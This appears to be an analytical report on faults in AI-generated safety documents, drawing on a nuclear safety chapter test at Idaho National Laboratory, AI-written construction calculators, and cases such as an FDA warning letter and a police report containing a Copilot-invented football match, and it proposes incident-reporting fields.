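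It may also have combined pressures from different plant designs. The emergency included a pressure of 1,865 psig for starting emergency injection and one of 585 psig for closing the steam lines. A reviewer who looked up each number separately might find both in genuine documents and approve them.

This was a single analysis, so it gives no error rates. Hildebrandt and Arigi also gave the model no plant data, to find out what it could produce from its training alone. A company would normally provide its own documents, as a team in Idaho did.

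### A nuclear safety chapter drafted in Idaho

The US Department of Energy authorises its nuclear facilities partly on the basis of a documented safety analysis, which covers the facility, its hazards and the measures that control them. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, a February 2026 report from Idaho National Laboratory, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues used AI to draft one chapter of a preliminary version of such an analysis. The chapter describes the plant and site and gives an overview of the safety case. The plant was a hypothetical, generic high-temperature gas reactor inside an existing building, the containment of an old experimental reactor. The laboratory has converted this building to test new reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat.

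The team gave the software design descriptions of the reactor's core, cooling, instruments, containment, utilities and ventilation. They also provided engineering calculations, including a hazards evaluation and an FMEA, along with a standard laboratory safety report and the industry guidelines for the chapter. They connected the software to the project's engineering database so it could look up design requirements.

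The software was a pre-release Microsoft tool that used GPT-4o to write permit documents. It splits the source documents into chunks, normally 1,200 tokens long in this test, and finds the chunks most relevant to the section it is writing. Several AI agents, which are copies of the model with different instructions, then research, write and review the text.

#### What the reviewers found

Nuclear safety analysts read the finished chapter. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which are features of other kinds of reactor. It gave a power of 600 megawatts, 30 times the building's maximum, and discussed hydrogen production, which had nothing to do with the project. It left out critical facts about the facility and gave few numbers. Some sections described what they should contain without providing it. The chapter also included parts of the prompts and of the agents' conversations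 with each other.

Sinha Roy and colleagues explain several of these faults. The software couldn't read tables or images, which contained many of the design values. Other values didn't exist yet because the hypothetical reactor's design was unfinished. A turn limit had cut the agents off mid-conversation, and the feature for checking the whole document wasn't working. The prompts for individual sections probably also failed to capture the level of detail that specialists expected.

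These explanations matter because one kind of fault can need different remedies. A missing number might require software that reads tables, a better prompt or a decision from an engineer. An investigator who recorded only "incomplete" would lose the information needed to choose among them.

#### A leak limit almost doubled

The team also gave the prompt for one section, on the major structures, to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2) and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The design document limits leakage from the sealed containment to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at 10 psig. Both newer models gave the correct limit, but the Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, which no source document supported. The team scored each system from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

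| Measure | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceable sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

ChatGPT got full marks for factual correctness even though it never mentioned the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The omission lowered its score for technical meaning, but a company that checked only for false statements would have found nothing wrong.

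Claude's perfect score may be slightly too high. Its text describes "2-out-of-4" voting, in which any two of four channels can shut the reactor down, but lists only three channels, A, B and C. The design documents may explain this, but Sinha Roy and colleagues don't comment on it. One section from each system is also a very small sample. Still, the large gap between GPT-4o and the newer models suggests that results from 2024 models overstate the errors a company would get today.

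The Idaho team couldn't switch to a newer model because its government cloud service had approved only GPT-4 models for generating text. The service planned to retire GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 and replace it with GPT-5.1. Security rules can keep an old model in use, so tests of the latest models may be a poor guide to the documents that regulated industries are producing.

#### How software settings changed the omissions

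The team also varied five of the tool's search settings, one at a time. Neighbouring chunks normally shared some text. When the team removed this overlap, the draft covered the reactor building and the auxiliary buildings but didn't reliably cover the cooling structures.

Another setting controlled how relevant a chunk had to be. With a low threshold, the draft included features common in nuclear plants, such as a secondary control centre, that had no clear basis in the project's documents. With the threshold at its maximum, the draft lost details such as the wind and snow loads. Raising the threshold therefore seemed to reduce fabrications but increase omissions.

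The team repeated the drafts for only one of the five settings, so chance may explain some of the differences. But a reviewer who approves a draft probably doesn't know what the relevance threshold was.

#### The estimated savings

The reviewers estimated that the chapter would cut the time needed to write the safety analysis by about 50%, but nobody timed the work. There was also no comparable human-written chapter, because the building's approved safety analysis used an older format. Elsewhere in the report, Sinha Roy and colleagues call the saving "demonstrated" and "validated", which is too strong for an estimate.

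The estimate could still be right. The draft gave the analysts an outline and a lot of usable text, and the people who produced it weren't nuclear safety specialists. But the estimate doesn't separate time spent writing from time spent checking. An analyst can delete a conversation between AI agents in seconds, but has to go back to the design document to find the wrong leak limit. The laboratory now plans to use the tool on an active project, a test bed called LOTUS, where it could time writing and checking separately.

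### Calculators that run but give wrong answers

A risk assessment may include a number calculated elsewhere, such as the load a scaffold can carry. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) tested what happens when construction workers ask AI to write their safety calculators. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and using the result without reading the code.

Uddin tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 requests in the style of a safety manager, a foreman or a worker. One request was for a quick app to tell whether a 15-foot trench needed a shield. Each model wrote a Python script for every request, making 450 scripts. Of these, 66 crashed, 210 ran and were correct, and 174 ran but broke the safety rules or got the calculation wrong. Uddin calls these 174 silent failures because the user sees an ordinary answer and no error message.

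| Model | Scripts that ran | Silent failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 80 | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 58 | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 36 | 35.3% |
| All three | 384 | 174 | 45.3% |

Claude had the lowest rate of silent failures but the most crashes. A crash is safer because nobody can use the answer. Uddin tested small models from 2024 and 2025 because workers were likely to use them in free versions of the chatbots. Each model had one attempt, with no follow-up questions. The 45.3% is therefore not an estimate for today's best models.

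The rates of invented data are harder to interpret because the instructions told every model to fill in realistic test values for anything missing. Uddin reports that the models invented missing data in 64.7% of the scripts for safety managers and 87.3% of those for workers. Uddin's marking scheme counted a script that assumed a soil type for a trench as an invention, even though it followed the instructions. The workers' requests also left out more information by design, so those scripts were almost certain to have more gaps. The silent failure rate is less affected because it mainly depends on formulas, safety factors and legal limits.

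Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the requests and judged the scripts, which is a weakness in the marking. Two software developers independently marked 90 of the scripts, and agreement among the three markers was high (kappa = 0.84). But the developers' expertise was in code, so they might have shared Gemini's mistakes about excavation or scaffolding rules.

Uddin recommends letting the model interpret a worker's request and then pass the numbers to a calculator that experts have already checked. That would remove most of the risk of a wrong formula, but someone would still have to make sure the model passed on the right soil type.

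### Who should write the first draft

In most of these tests, the AI wrote an analysis and people then reviewed it. Siddique argues that this order can make the final analysis worse than one written without AI. An engineer who starts from an AI draft may think only about the kinds of failure it lists, spend most of their time checking those, and doubt any hazard the AI didn't mention. Managers may also allow less time because the draft took only minutes. Siddique calls the resulting loss of human insight the "competence shadow".

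The paper turns this into a formula. Let *a* be the share of hazards the AI finds and *h* the share a person would find alone. Let *s* be how much of the person's ability to find other hazards survives the influence of the draft, and *t* the effect of having less time. The share that the AI and one reviewer find together is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *t* × *h*

The first term is what the AI finds, and the second is what the reviewer adds. Siddique uses *a* = 0.65, *h* = 0.85 and *t* = 0.6. The paper gets *s* = 0.168 by multiplying 0.8 for narrower thinking, 0.3 for the share of effort left for exploration, and 0.7 for the share of the reviewer's own findings that survive self-doubt. With these values, the AI and reviewer together score 68%, compared with 85% for the person alone.

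| Way of working | Predicted share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, one person reviews | 68% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| People do the analysis, AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| One person does the analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique based these percentages on plausible illustrative inputs, not experiments, and asks other researchers to measure those inputs. The closest empirical evidence in the paper is a field experiment with 758 consultants on tasks other than safety analysis. AI assistance lowered their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

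The formulas also don't support every conclusion. In the arrangement with three people, removing the AI changes the predicted result by less than 0.2 percentage points, so nearly all the benefit comes from the two extra people. The 90% figure for working first and asking the AI later assumes that the person has the usual amount of time. With the 40% cut that Siddique applies to reviewers, it falls to about 67%, slightly worse than reviewing an AI draft. The paper also mistakenly states that reviewing an AI draft would match the person alone once the AI finds 74% of hazards, but the formula gives 84%.

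The basic idea is still reasonable and would be easy to test. A company could have some engineers list a machine's hazards before they see the AI draft and others afterwards, then compare the lists. An engineer who had already written down "compressed air" as a hazard of the mill's debarker would be much more likely to notice that a polished procedure omitted it.

### Automatic checks and their blind spots

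*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) proposes software that checks an STPA as a language model writes it. The model first lists the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. Ordinary code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply, so it can't skip one unnoticed.

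Eight automatic checks then look for problems such as vague wording, missing confidence levels and standards that aren't on a reference list. If any check finds an error, the software won't produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the check. The engineer can always read the failed draft to fix it. The software also logs the model, its settings and a digital fingerprint of every prompt and answer, which would help an investigator trace how a draft was produced. It can run several models on the same system and highlight where their answers differ.

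The researchers derived the rules by carrying out an STPA of AI analysis tools. There are 21 rules for the content of an analysis and eight for matters like logging. To test them, the team wrote 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as inventing a citation or claiming too much confidence, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Adding the 21 content rules to a prompt that had none raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 and the share of fully safe answers from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest barely changed the score.

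This is good evidence that specific instructions improve how a model responds to tricky requests, but not that the resulting analyses find more hazards. The researchers wrote the scoring scheme themselves, and they acknowledge that no practising safety engineers have independently scored the answers or the analyses.

The amount of analysis also depended heavily on the model. On three ordinary systems (a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but a company that chose a model on price could get a list a quarter as long without knowing it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most recent model in the paper, was used in the software's analysis of itself but not in this comparison.

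The slots cover only the controllers and commands that the AI lists. If it leaves out the debarker's air valve, the code won't create slots for the valve, and the analysis can pass every check without mentioning compressed air. Someone who knows the machine has to check the list before the software fills in the rest.

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has developed a workflow for hazard analysis that restricts the model's role, requires outputs in a standard format and adds explicit checkpoints for engineers. The institute argues that simply prompting a model to list hazards gives results that are inconsistently structured and hard to trace to their inputs. The most useful checkpoint for catching omissions would probably be one after the list of equipment, since every later step depends on that list.

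### Which faults are old and which are new

The table compares the faults found in these tests with the Department of Energy's cause codes for written instructions. For some hazard analyses, the match is only an analogy.

| Fault in the AI text | Example | Closest older category | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing system or step | No mention of the reactor protection system | Incomplete/situation not covered | Common to both |
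| Wrong calculation | 174 construction scripts that ran but were wrong | Data/computations wrong/incomplete | Common to both |
| Vague or padded text | Sections that describe what they should contain | Unclear/complex wording or grammar | Common to both |
| Details from another system | Boric acid control in a gas reactor | Facts wrong/requirements not correct | Old fault, new cause |
| Number with no source | A leak limit of 10,500 instead of 5,500 | Facts wrong/requirements not correct | Partly new |
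| False assurance about method | Component failures that "follow" the STPA guideline | Facts wrong/requirements not correct | Partly new |
| AI agents' conversation in the text | First-person comments on the draft | None | New |
| Contents that depend on search settings | Cooling structures missing without overlap | None | New |

Omissions and wrong facts account for most of the serious faults, and both have long appeared in human-written documents. People also introduce details from another system when they copy text from one plant's documents to another's and forget to change it. They usually copy from a particular document, which an investigator can find. Such details in the model's analysis may combine several sources or come from no document at all, as the leak limit apparently did.

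The new faults aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A conversation between AI agents in the middle of a safety chapter is embarrassing, but any reader will notice it. The effect of search settings is more worrying because the resulting omission looks ordinary, and a reviewer of the text won't see that the software's configuration caused it.

These tests can't show whether AI makes the old faults more or less often than people do. Lee and colleagues treated the experts' worksheet as the standard, so they couldn't count the experts' errors. Sinha Roy and colleagues had no human-written chapter for comparison, and Uddin didn't ask engineers to write calculators. A fair comparison would give engineers and a current model the same documents, remove anything that identifies the writer, and have the same experts mark both sets of drafts.

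## Errors found in AI-written safety documents in use

Researchers who test a language model know which model they used, what they asked it and what it wrote. Those details are often missing for documents in real use, because a fault may become public only when a regulator or an inquiry finds it months later. Two of the best-documented cases involve an American drug company's procedures and an English police force's report on a football match. A Canadian regulator has also listed the faults it sees in AI-written documents, and a company that sells safety equipment has surveyed workers about them.

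### A drug company that didn't review its AI procedures

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. In October 2025, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the plant and learned that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. According to the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, the company had used AI to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. Patients depend on accurate specifications, which set the standards a drug has to meet, and accurate master records, which give the instructions for making each batch.

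The FDA cited the company under 21 CFR 211.22(c) for not reviewing these documents to make sure they were accurate and followed the rules. That regulation makes a drug company's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It doesn't mention AI, and a company that issued a consultant's procedures without checking them would also break it. If Purolea starts making drugs again, an authorised person from its quality unit will have to review and clear anything an AI agent writes or recommends.

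Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who thinks the FDA objects to the missing review and not to AI drafting. That seems right, since the FDA explains in its warning letter what a company must do if it uses AI to help write documents. Richardson also calls the documents "completely inaccurate", but the FDA doesn't identify a false statement in any of them. They may well have been bad, but the letter is evidence of a missing review, not of a particular fault in the documents.

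The closest thing to a specific fault in the letter is an omission. The company had distributed its drugs without first doing process validation, which means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specifications. A separate rule, 21 CFR 211.100, requires this. When the investigators pointed it out, the owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement.

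This reply doesn't show what went wrong. If the company asked for everything it needed to comply and the AI left out validation, that was a serious omission. If the company asked only for a batch record, the AI may have done exactly what it was told. The AI may also have mentioned validation in an answer that nobody read closely. The owner had a reason to blame the software, and the letter doesn't include the conversation with the AI.

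Reading the documents more carefully might not have helped either. A reviewer can notice that validation is missing only if they know the rules require it, and Richardson had the impression that nobody at the company knew enough to recognise a wrong answer from AI. The FDA advised the company to hire a qualified consultant if it resumes production, which would address this lack of knowledge better than having the owner reread each draft.

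### Purolea's other violations

Most of the letter describes other problems, which the FDA doesn't attribute to AI-written text. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the plant, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. The company also released drugs without testing them for microorganisms, and accepted its suppliers' test results without checking that they were reliable.

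The AI documents are harder to rule out as a cause of the missing tests. AI wrote the drug specifications, which would be expected to include a limit for microorganisms. The AI may have left the limit out, leading staff to release untested drugs, in which case the document was at fault. Or the specification may have included the limit and staff ignored it, in which case the document was not at fault. The letter is consistent with either explanation.

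An investigator using the US Department of Energy's cause codes could assign A4B2C06 with some confidence, because the company had no adequate process for keeping its documents accurate. A5B2C08, "Incomplete/situation not covered", would apply only if one of the AI-written documents should have covered validation and didn't. If the company had no written instructions for validation, A5B3C01, "Lack of written communication", would fit better. The training branch might also apply, since the owner didn't know about a basic legal requirement.

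The company has stopped making drugs, but some of its products were still on the market and within their expiry dates when the FDA wrote the letter. The agency asked how the company would verify that those products met their specifications. If AI wrote the specifications and nobody reviewed them, someone would have to check them first.

### A football match that never took place

Councils in England can set up safety advisory groups, in which the police, the council and other bodies advise on event safety. On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's group advised the football club Aston Villa to give no tickets to visiting fans for its match against Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to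 set out their evidence in writing so that the group could reconsider the question on 24 October.

In that report, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, lists this as one of eight inaccuracies. Someone from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

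Senior officers had given a different account. According to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable blamed "social media scraping" when the committee asked in December. In January he told it that the force didn't use AI and had found the match through a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this and confirmed that the source was Copilot. The committee accepted that he hadn't meant to mislead it. It had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff hadn't told him about it at first.

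It took 80 days, two parliamentary hearings and an official inspection to establish where one sentence came from, even though national newspapers and members of parliament were already examining the report. An investigator looking into a minor injury at a factory would be unlikely to trace a sentence to its source.

A senior officer prepared the police report from several sources, and nobody has suggested that a language model drafted most of it. But it contained at least one claim that came from AI. A rule that covers only documents drafted by AI would not apply to a case like this.

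#### Eight errors and their sources

The inspectors compared the report with Dutch official records and interviewed the Dutch police commanders. The last column sorts the errors by type.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Fabrication |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 | Unsupported number |
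| Over 200 of the fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact | Merged sources |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities | Overstatement |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags | Overstatement |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was a single report of an assault on one driver | Overstatement |
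| They threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw a Maccabi fan into a canal | Reversal |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss | Overstatement |

The chief constable later told the Home Affairs Committee that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. A person therefore seems to have taken a number from one event and attached it to another, much as the AI-drafted nuclear safety chapter gave a gas reactor the boric acid control of a different reactor type. The 5,000 officers and the invented West Ham match both look like ordinary facts, and a reader couldn't tell which one came from AI.

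The source of the other six errors is less clear. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, but it didn't match that evidence to individual sentences. Poor human record-keeping also makes the errors harder to trace. An officer who met the Dutch police by video on 1 October turned his handwritten notes into an email and then threw the notes away, so Cooke couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

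#### Whether AI affected the ban

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the report containing it came eight days later. But AI may have contributed to the ban earlier. On 10 October, the officer in overall command wrote to the group's chair about the disorder in Amsterdam, and the Home Affairs Committee found that some of the questionable information in that letter came from an AI search. The police didn't repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke points out that the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they decided what to recommend.

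The police also had good reasons to worry that had nothing to do with AI. They had reliable intelligence about tension in the area, including a call for some local people to "arm themselves", and both Cooke and the committee accepted that the match was high-risk. The committee complained that the force's evidence emphasised the danger from Maccabi fans and played down the danger to them. Nobody has linked this imbalance to Copilot, but in a risk assessment it is close to an omission, and it may have mattered more than the invented match.

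All eight inaccuracies would go under A5B2C07, "Facts wrong/requirements not correct". The same code covers the invented match and an exaggerated number of injuries, although only the invented match means that someone has to find out what else the police took from Copilot.

The codes for people and management fit better. Cooke and the committee both concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment, which is code A3B3C03 in the tree. Officers who already thought Maccabi fans were unusually dangerous would have had less reason to question a search result that supported their view. A4B2C06 also fits, because some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence wasn't involved in preparing the report.

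More details may still come out. The IOPC (2026), the independent body that investigates police conduct in England and Wales, opened its investigation in January and said it would examine how the force obtained its information and what checks were in place. In August, the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC says that disciplinary proceedings won't necessarily follow. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work.

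### Wrong provinces and missing hazards in New Brunswick

WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, has seen enough faulty AI documents to issue a warning about them. Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026) lists the problems the regulator has observed:

- references to the laws of other Canadian provinces
- references to American safety standards
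- inaccurate or incomplete content
- missing workplace hazards or required procedures
- privacy and confidentiality concerns

Tobin, the head of a safety-training company, had used an invented example to warn employers about several of the same faults. A regulator has now seen them in documents from actual employers, which supports the warning. The documents probably refer to the wrong laws because New Brunswick is a small province, and the text used to train AI models contains far more about American rules than about its Occupational Health and Safety Act.

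The regulator allows employers to use AI but holds them responsible for the result. It tells them to check that every reference to a law or standard is accurate, current and specific to New Brunswick. That check would catch the first two faults on the list, but not missing hazards. For those, the regulator relies on the employer's knowledge of the workplace.

The published list has no counts, so it can't show which fault is most common or what share of AI documents contain any of these faults. The way people recognise AI documents could also distort the list. An inspector who finds Ontario law in a New Brunswick policy has a reason to suspect AI, while a draft that cites the right law but leaves out a hazard may pass as human work. References to the wrong province could then seem more typical of AI than they are. Some of the suspected AI documents might also have been written by people, because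 an employer who copies a template from an Ontario website will make the same mistake.

Ontario's auditor general provided a clearer number for medicine. According to the same article, nine of the 20 AI transcription systems that the province evaluated for doctors fabricated clinical information, such as referrals that had never happened. This number counts systems rather than documents, so it doesn't show how often a patient's notes would be wrong, but it does include the systems that passed.

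Most of the New Brunswick faults fit a code in the Department of Energy's tree. Missing hazards and procedures fit A5B2C08 well, and inaccurate content fits A5B2C07. A policy that cites another province's law may need both codes. The privacy concerns don't fit any of the 16 codes for written text. The concern might be that a document revealed an employee's medical details, or that someone typed those details into a chatbot to get the document, in which case the finished text could be faultless.

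### What 514 American workers reported

TRADESAFE, an American supplier of lockout devices and other safety equipment, surveyed 514 American workers in September 2026. The respondents worked in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades (Tilo, *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, 2026). The company published the results on 6 October (Occupational Health & Safety, *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures*, 2026).

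Of the workers surveyed, 36% said they had seen an AI-generated safety document with an error such as an outdated requirement, a vague instruction or a missing hazard step. One in five said they had witnessed an adverse outcome linked to such an error.

| Outcome that workers linked to an AI document | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Near miss | 11% |
| Minor injury | 7% |
| Failed inspection | 6% |
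| Damage to equipment or property | 5% |
| Serious injury | 3% |
| Any of these | 20% |

The five outcomes add up to 32%, so some workers must have reported more than one. If the percentages are shares of all 514 workers, about 185 had seen a faulty document, 103 had witnessed an adverse outcome and 15 had witnessed a serious injury. This is the only one of the four sources that mentions injuries from AI-written safety documents, so it would be useful to know how reliable it is.

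TRADESAFE sells lockout equipment, so it benefits when employers worry about their lockout procedures. That is a reason to look closely at the survey's method, though it doesn't make the answers false. The articles about the survey don't explain how TRADESAFE found its respondents. If it had chosen them at random, the 20% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. Without random selection, people with a bad experience of AI may have been more likely to answer. That could be the biggest source of error, and the margin doesn't account for it.

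The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Only 399 of the 514 workers knew how their workplace produced its safety documents, and 51% of those, about 203 people, said their organisation used generative AI to help write them. If 185 workers had seen a faulty AI document, that equals 91% of the people who knew their employer used AI. Nearly all of them may have seen one, but it seems more likely that some workers were thinking of a previous job, that some guessed that AI had written a bad document, or that the 36% is a share of a smaller group.

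Many workers may have been guessing whether AI wrote their safety documents, because only 31% of frontline workers said they could see how the documents were made, compared with 76% of company leaders. A worker who gets a vague, wordy procedure may assume that a chatbot wrote it. The survey also doesn't appear to have measured how often workers had seen the same faults in human-written documents. Anyone who has worked in a factory for long has probably seen an outdated procedure, so we can't tell from the 36% whether AI makes safety documents better or worse.

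Respondents to this survey also had to judge whether the document caused the outcome. That can be difficult, as with the mechanic's death at the South Carolina mill, where the procedure was incomplete and the mechanic hadn't fully followed it. A witness might blame the procedure, the mechanic or both. The published results don't identify any of the incidents, so nobody can check the responses against an investigation.

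The survey would still matter even if only a small part of it were right. If five of the 15 serious injuries did involve a faulty AI-written document, they might already be in OSHA's records, but no field would identify them as AI cases.

#### Who thinks the documents get reviewed

In the survey, 49% of respondents said that someone independently reviewed AI drafts before use, but their answers depended heavily on their jobs.

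| Job | Share reporting independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

Only 23% of safety professionals reported an independent review. This is more worrying than the figure for frontline workers, who may not see reviews happen, because safety professionals are often the people who would do them. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) presents the same result as 77% of safety professionals not reporting an independent review. Some of that 77% may not have known whether there was a review, so they didn't necessarily all say there was none. The articles also don't give the number of safety professionals in the sample. If there were only 30, the 23% would represent seven people.

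Herbert Post, a vice president at TRADESAFE, thinks leaders may assume that someone has checked a document when the people closest to the task know that nobody has. The Purolea case is an extreme example of a missing review. Post wants someone who knows the equipment to check and sign each lockout procedure, which is sensible whether or not the survey's other numbers are accurate.

#### Who workers blame

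In an experiment within the survey, TRADESAFE gave each respondent a scenario in which a safety procedure contained a mistake. It randomly varied whether a person had written the procedure, AI had drafted it and a person had reviewed it, or AI had drafted it without review. When the unreviewed AI draft caused a serious injury, 56% held either the company's leaders or its safety department responsible, compared with 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed AI draft.

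If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly 171 people. With groups of that size, the 17-point difference between the unreviewed and reviewed AI drafts would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the seven-point difference between the unreviewed AI draft and the human-written procedure easily could. Respondents seem to have cared more about whether anyone checked the document than about who wrote it.

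Only 9% blamed the employee who handled the unreviewed draft. Accident records, by contrast, often list a worker's failure to follow the procedure as a cause. If these respondents were coding the incident, most would probably choose a management code such as A4B2C06.

### How well the old codes fit

The table lists the main faults from all four sources. As before, a good fit means the code shows what needs correcting.

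| Source | Fault | Closest code | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purolea | No review of AI-written procedures | A4B2C06, document quality process | Good |
| Purolea | No mention of process validation | A5B2C08, incomplete | Uncertain |
| West Midlands Police | A match that never took place | A5B2C07, facts wrong | Partial |
| West Midlands Police | 5,000 officers instead of 1,200 | A5B2C07, facts wrong | Good |
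| West Midlands Police | Too little scrutiny of claims that supported the force's view | A3B3C03, confirmation bias | Good |
| WorkSafeNB | Another province's or country's rules | A5B2C07 and A5B2C08 | Partial |
| WorkSafeNB | Missing workplace hazards | A5B2C08, incomplete | Good |
| WorkSafeNB | Privacy and confidentiality | None | No fit |
| TRADESAFE | Outdated requirement | A5B2C07, facts wrong | Good |
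| TRADESAFE | Vague instruction | A5B1C07, unclear wording | Good |
| TRADESAFE | Missing hazard step | A5B2C08, incomplete | Good |

The old codes can describe most of these faults. As with the hypothetical examples, they fit fabrication and rules from the wrong place least well. Trained investigators might disagree with some of these choices, especially for Purolea, where it isn't certain that the omission was in a document.

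Only three of the 16 codes for written text appear in the table, which may be due to the sources rather than to AI. An investigator has to see the steps to assign a code such as "Wrong sequence" or "Equipment identification LTA", and none of the four sources includes a full AI-written procedure. "Inaccurate or incomplete content" could cover a wrong valve, a wrong limit or steps in a dangerous order. The absence of these errors from the table therefore doesn't show that AI rarely makes them.

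The invented match is the only error here that anyone has traced to a named AI tool and a particular sentence, probably because a false statement is easier to trace than an omission.

### Missing details about the AI

None of the sources contains enough information to reproduce an error.

| Source | AI tool | Prompt | What the AI wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purolea | "AI agents", with the name apparently redacted | Not given | Not given |
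| West Midlands Police | Microsoft Copilot, version not given | Not given | Only the claim as it appeared in the police report |
| WorkSafeNB | Not given | Not given | General descriptions of faults |
| TRADESAFE | Not given | Not given | General descriptions of faults |

Even the name "Copilot" doesn't settle much, because Microsoft uses it for several products and changes the models behind them.

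The explanation for the error could depend on the prompt. If a member of staff asked Copilot when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and it made up a match against West Ham, the model fabricated the match. If the question was what had happened when Maccabi played West Ham, the false match came from the person, and the model's mistake was to accept it as true. The police would need to warn staff about unsupported answers in the first case and about leading questions in the second.

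The same problem affects the Purolea case. Richardson told Eglovitch that the FDA had looked at the AI's output but not the company's input, and Richardson guessed that the company was using an ordinary commercial product. If the company had given the AI the federal drug manufacturing rules and the AI still left out validation, the model or the software around it was probably at fault. If the company had typed in a product name and asked for some procedures, a better prompt might have prevented the omission.

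It would also help to have both the AI's original draft and the version that people used. A reviewer may correct ten errors in a draft and miss one, or add an error the AI never made. Without both versions, an investigator can't tell whether the reviewer made the document better or worse.

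## Proposals for AI-specific fields in incident reports

Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to report AI incidents, some of which would collect the missing prompts and drafts. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many risks of advanced AI depend on context and may appear only after release, so they want a reporting system like those in healthcare and transport. A lockout procedure that omits a step for one machine's air cylinder is such a risk, because no general test of the model would reveal it.

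### Information needed to explain a document fault

The list in this table comes from the cases and tests described so far, not from a published standard.

| Information needed | Reason |
|---|---|
| Whether AI drafted all, part or none of the text | West Midlands Police took 80 days to trace one sentence |
| AI system and version | GPT-4o almost doubled a leak limit that two newer models got right |
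| Prompt and source documents | Purolea's request to its AI agents is unknown |
| Draft as generated and as issued | A reviewer may correct errors or add them |
| Who reviewed it | Company leaders and safety professionals gave very different accounts of reviews |
| Type of fault | One cause code covers both an invented match and an exaggerated number |
| Where someone caught it | A fault caught in review rarely leaves an incident record |
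| Where else the same text is in use | One prompt can put the same omission into 200 procedures |

The first field would be more useful if it also listed templates, consultants and manufacturers' manuals as possible origins. Otherwise analysts could count the faulty documents that came from AI but couldn't compare that number with the numbers from other sources. The field also needs an option for documents that AI wrote only in part, such as the police report, which was mostly human work.

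The reviewer field would usually need only a job title and a note of what the person checked. An entry such as "Maintenance supervisor, compared document with the machine" would give an investigator more information than a signature.

Recording the stage at which each fault was found would help with reporting bias. Suppose a company finds 45 faults during reviews and five more when workers use the procedures. Incident records alone would include only the five. Counting both groups shows that reviewers missed at least five of 50 faults, or 10%. The share is higher if some faults are still undiscovered.

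### Three kinds of cause for AI agents

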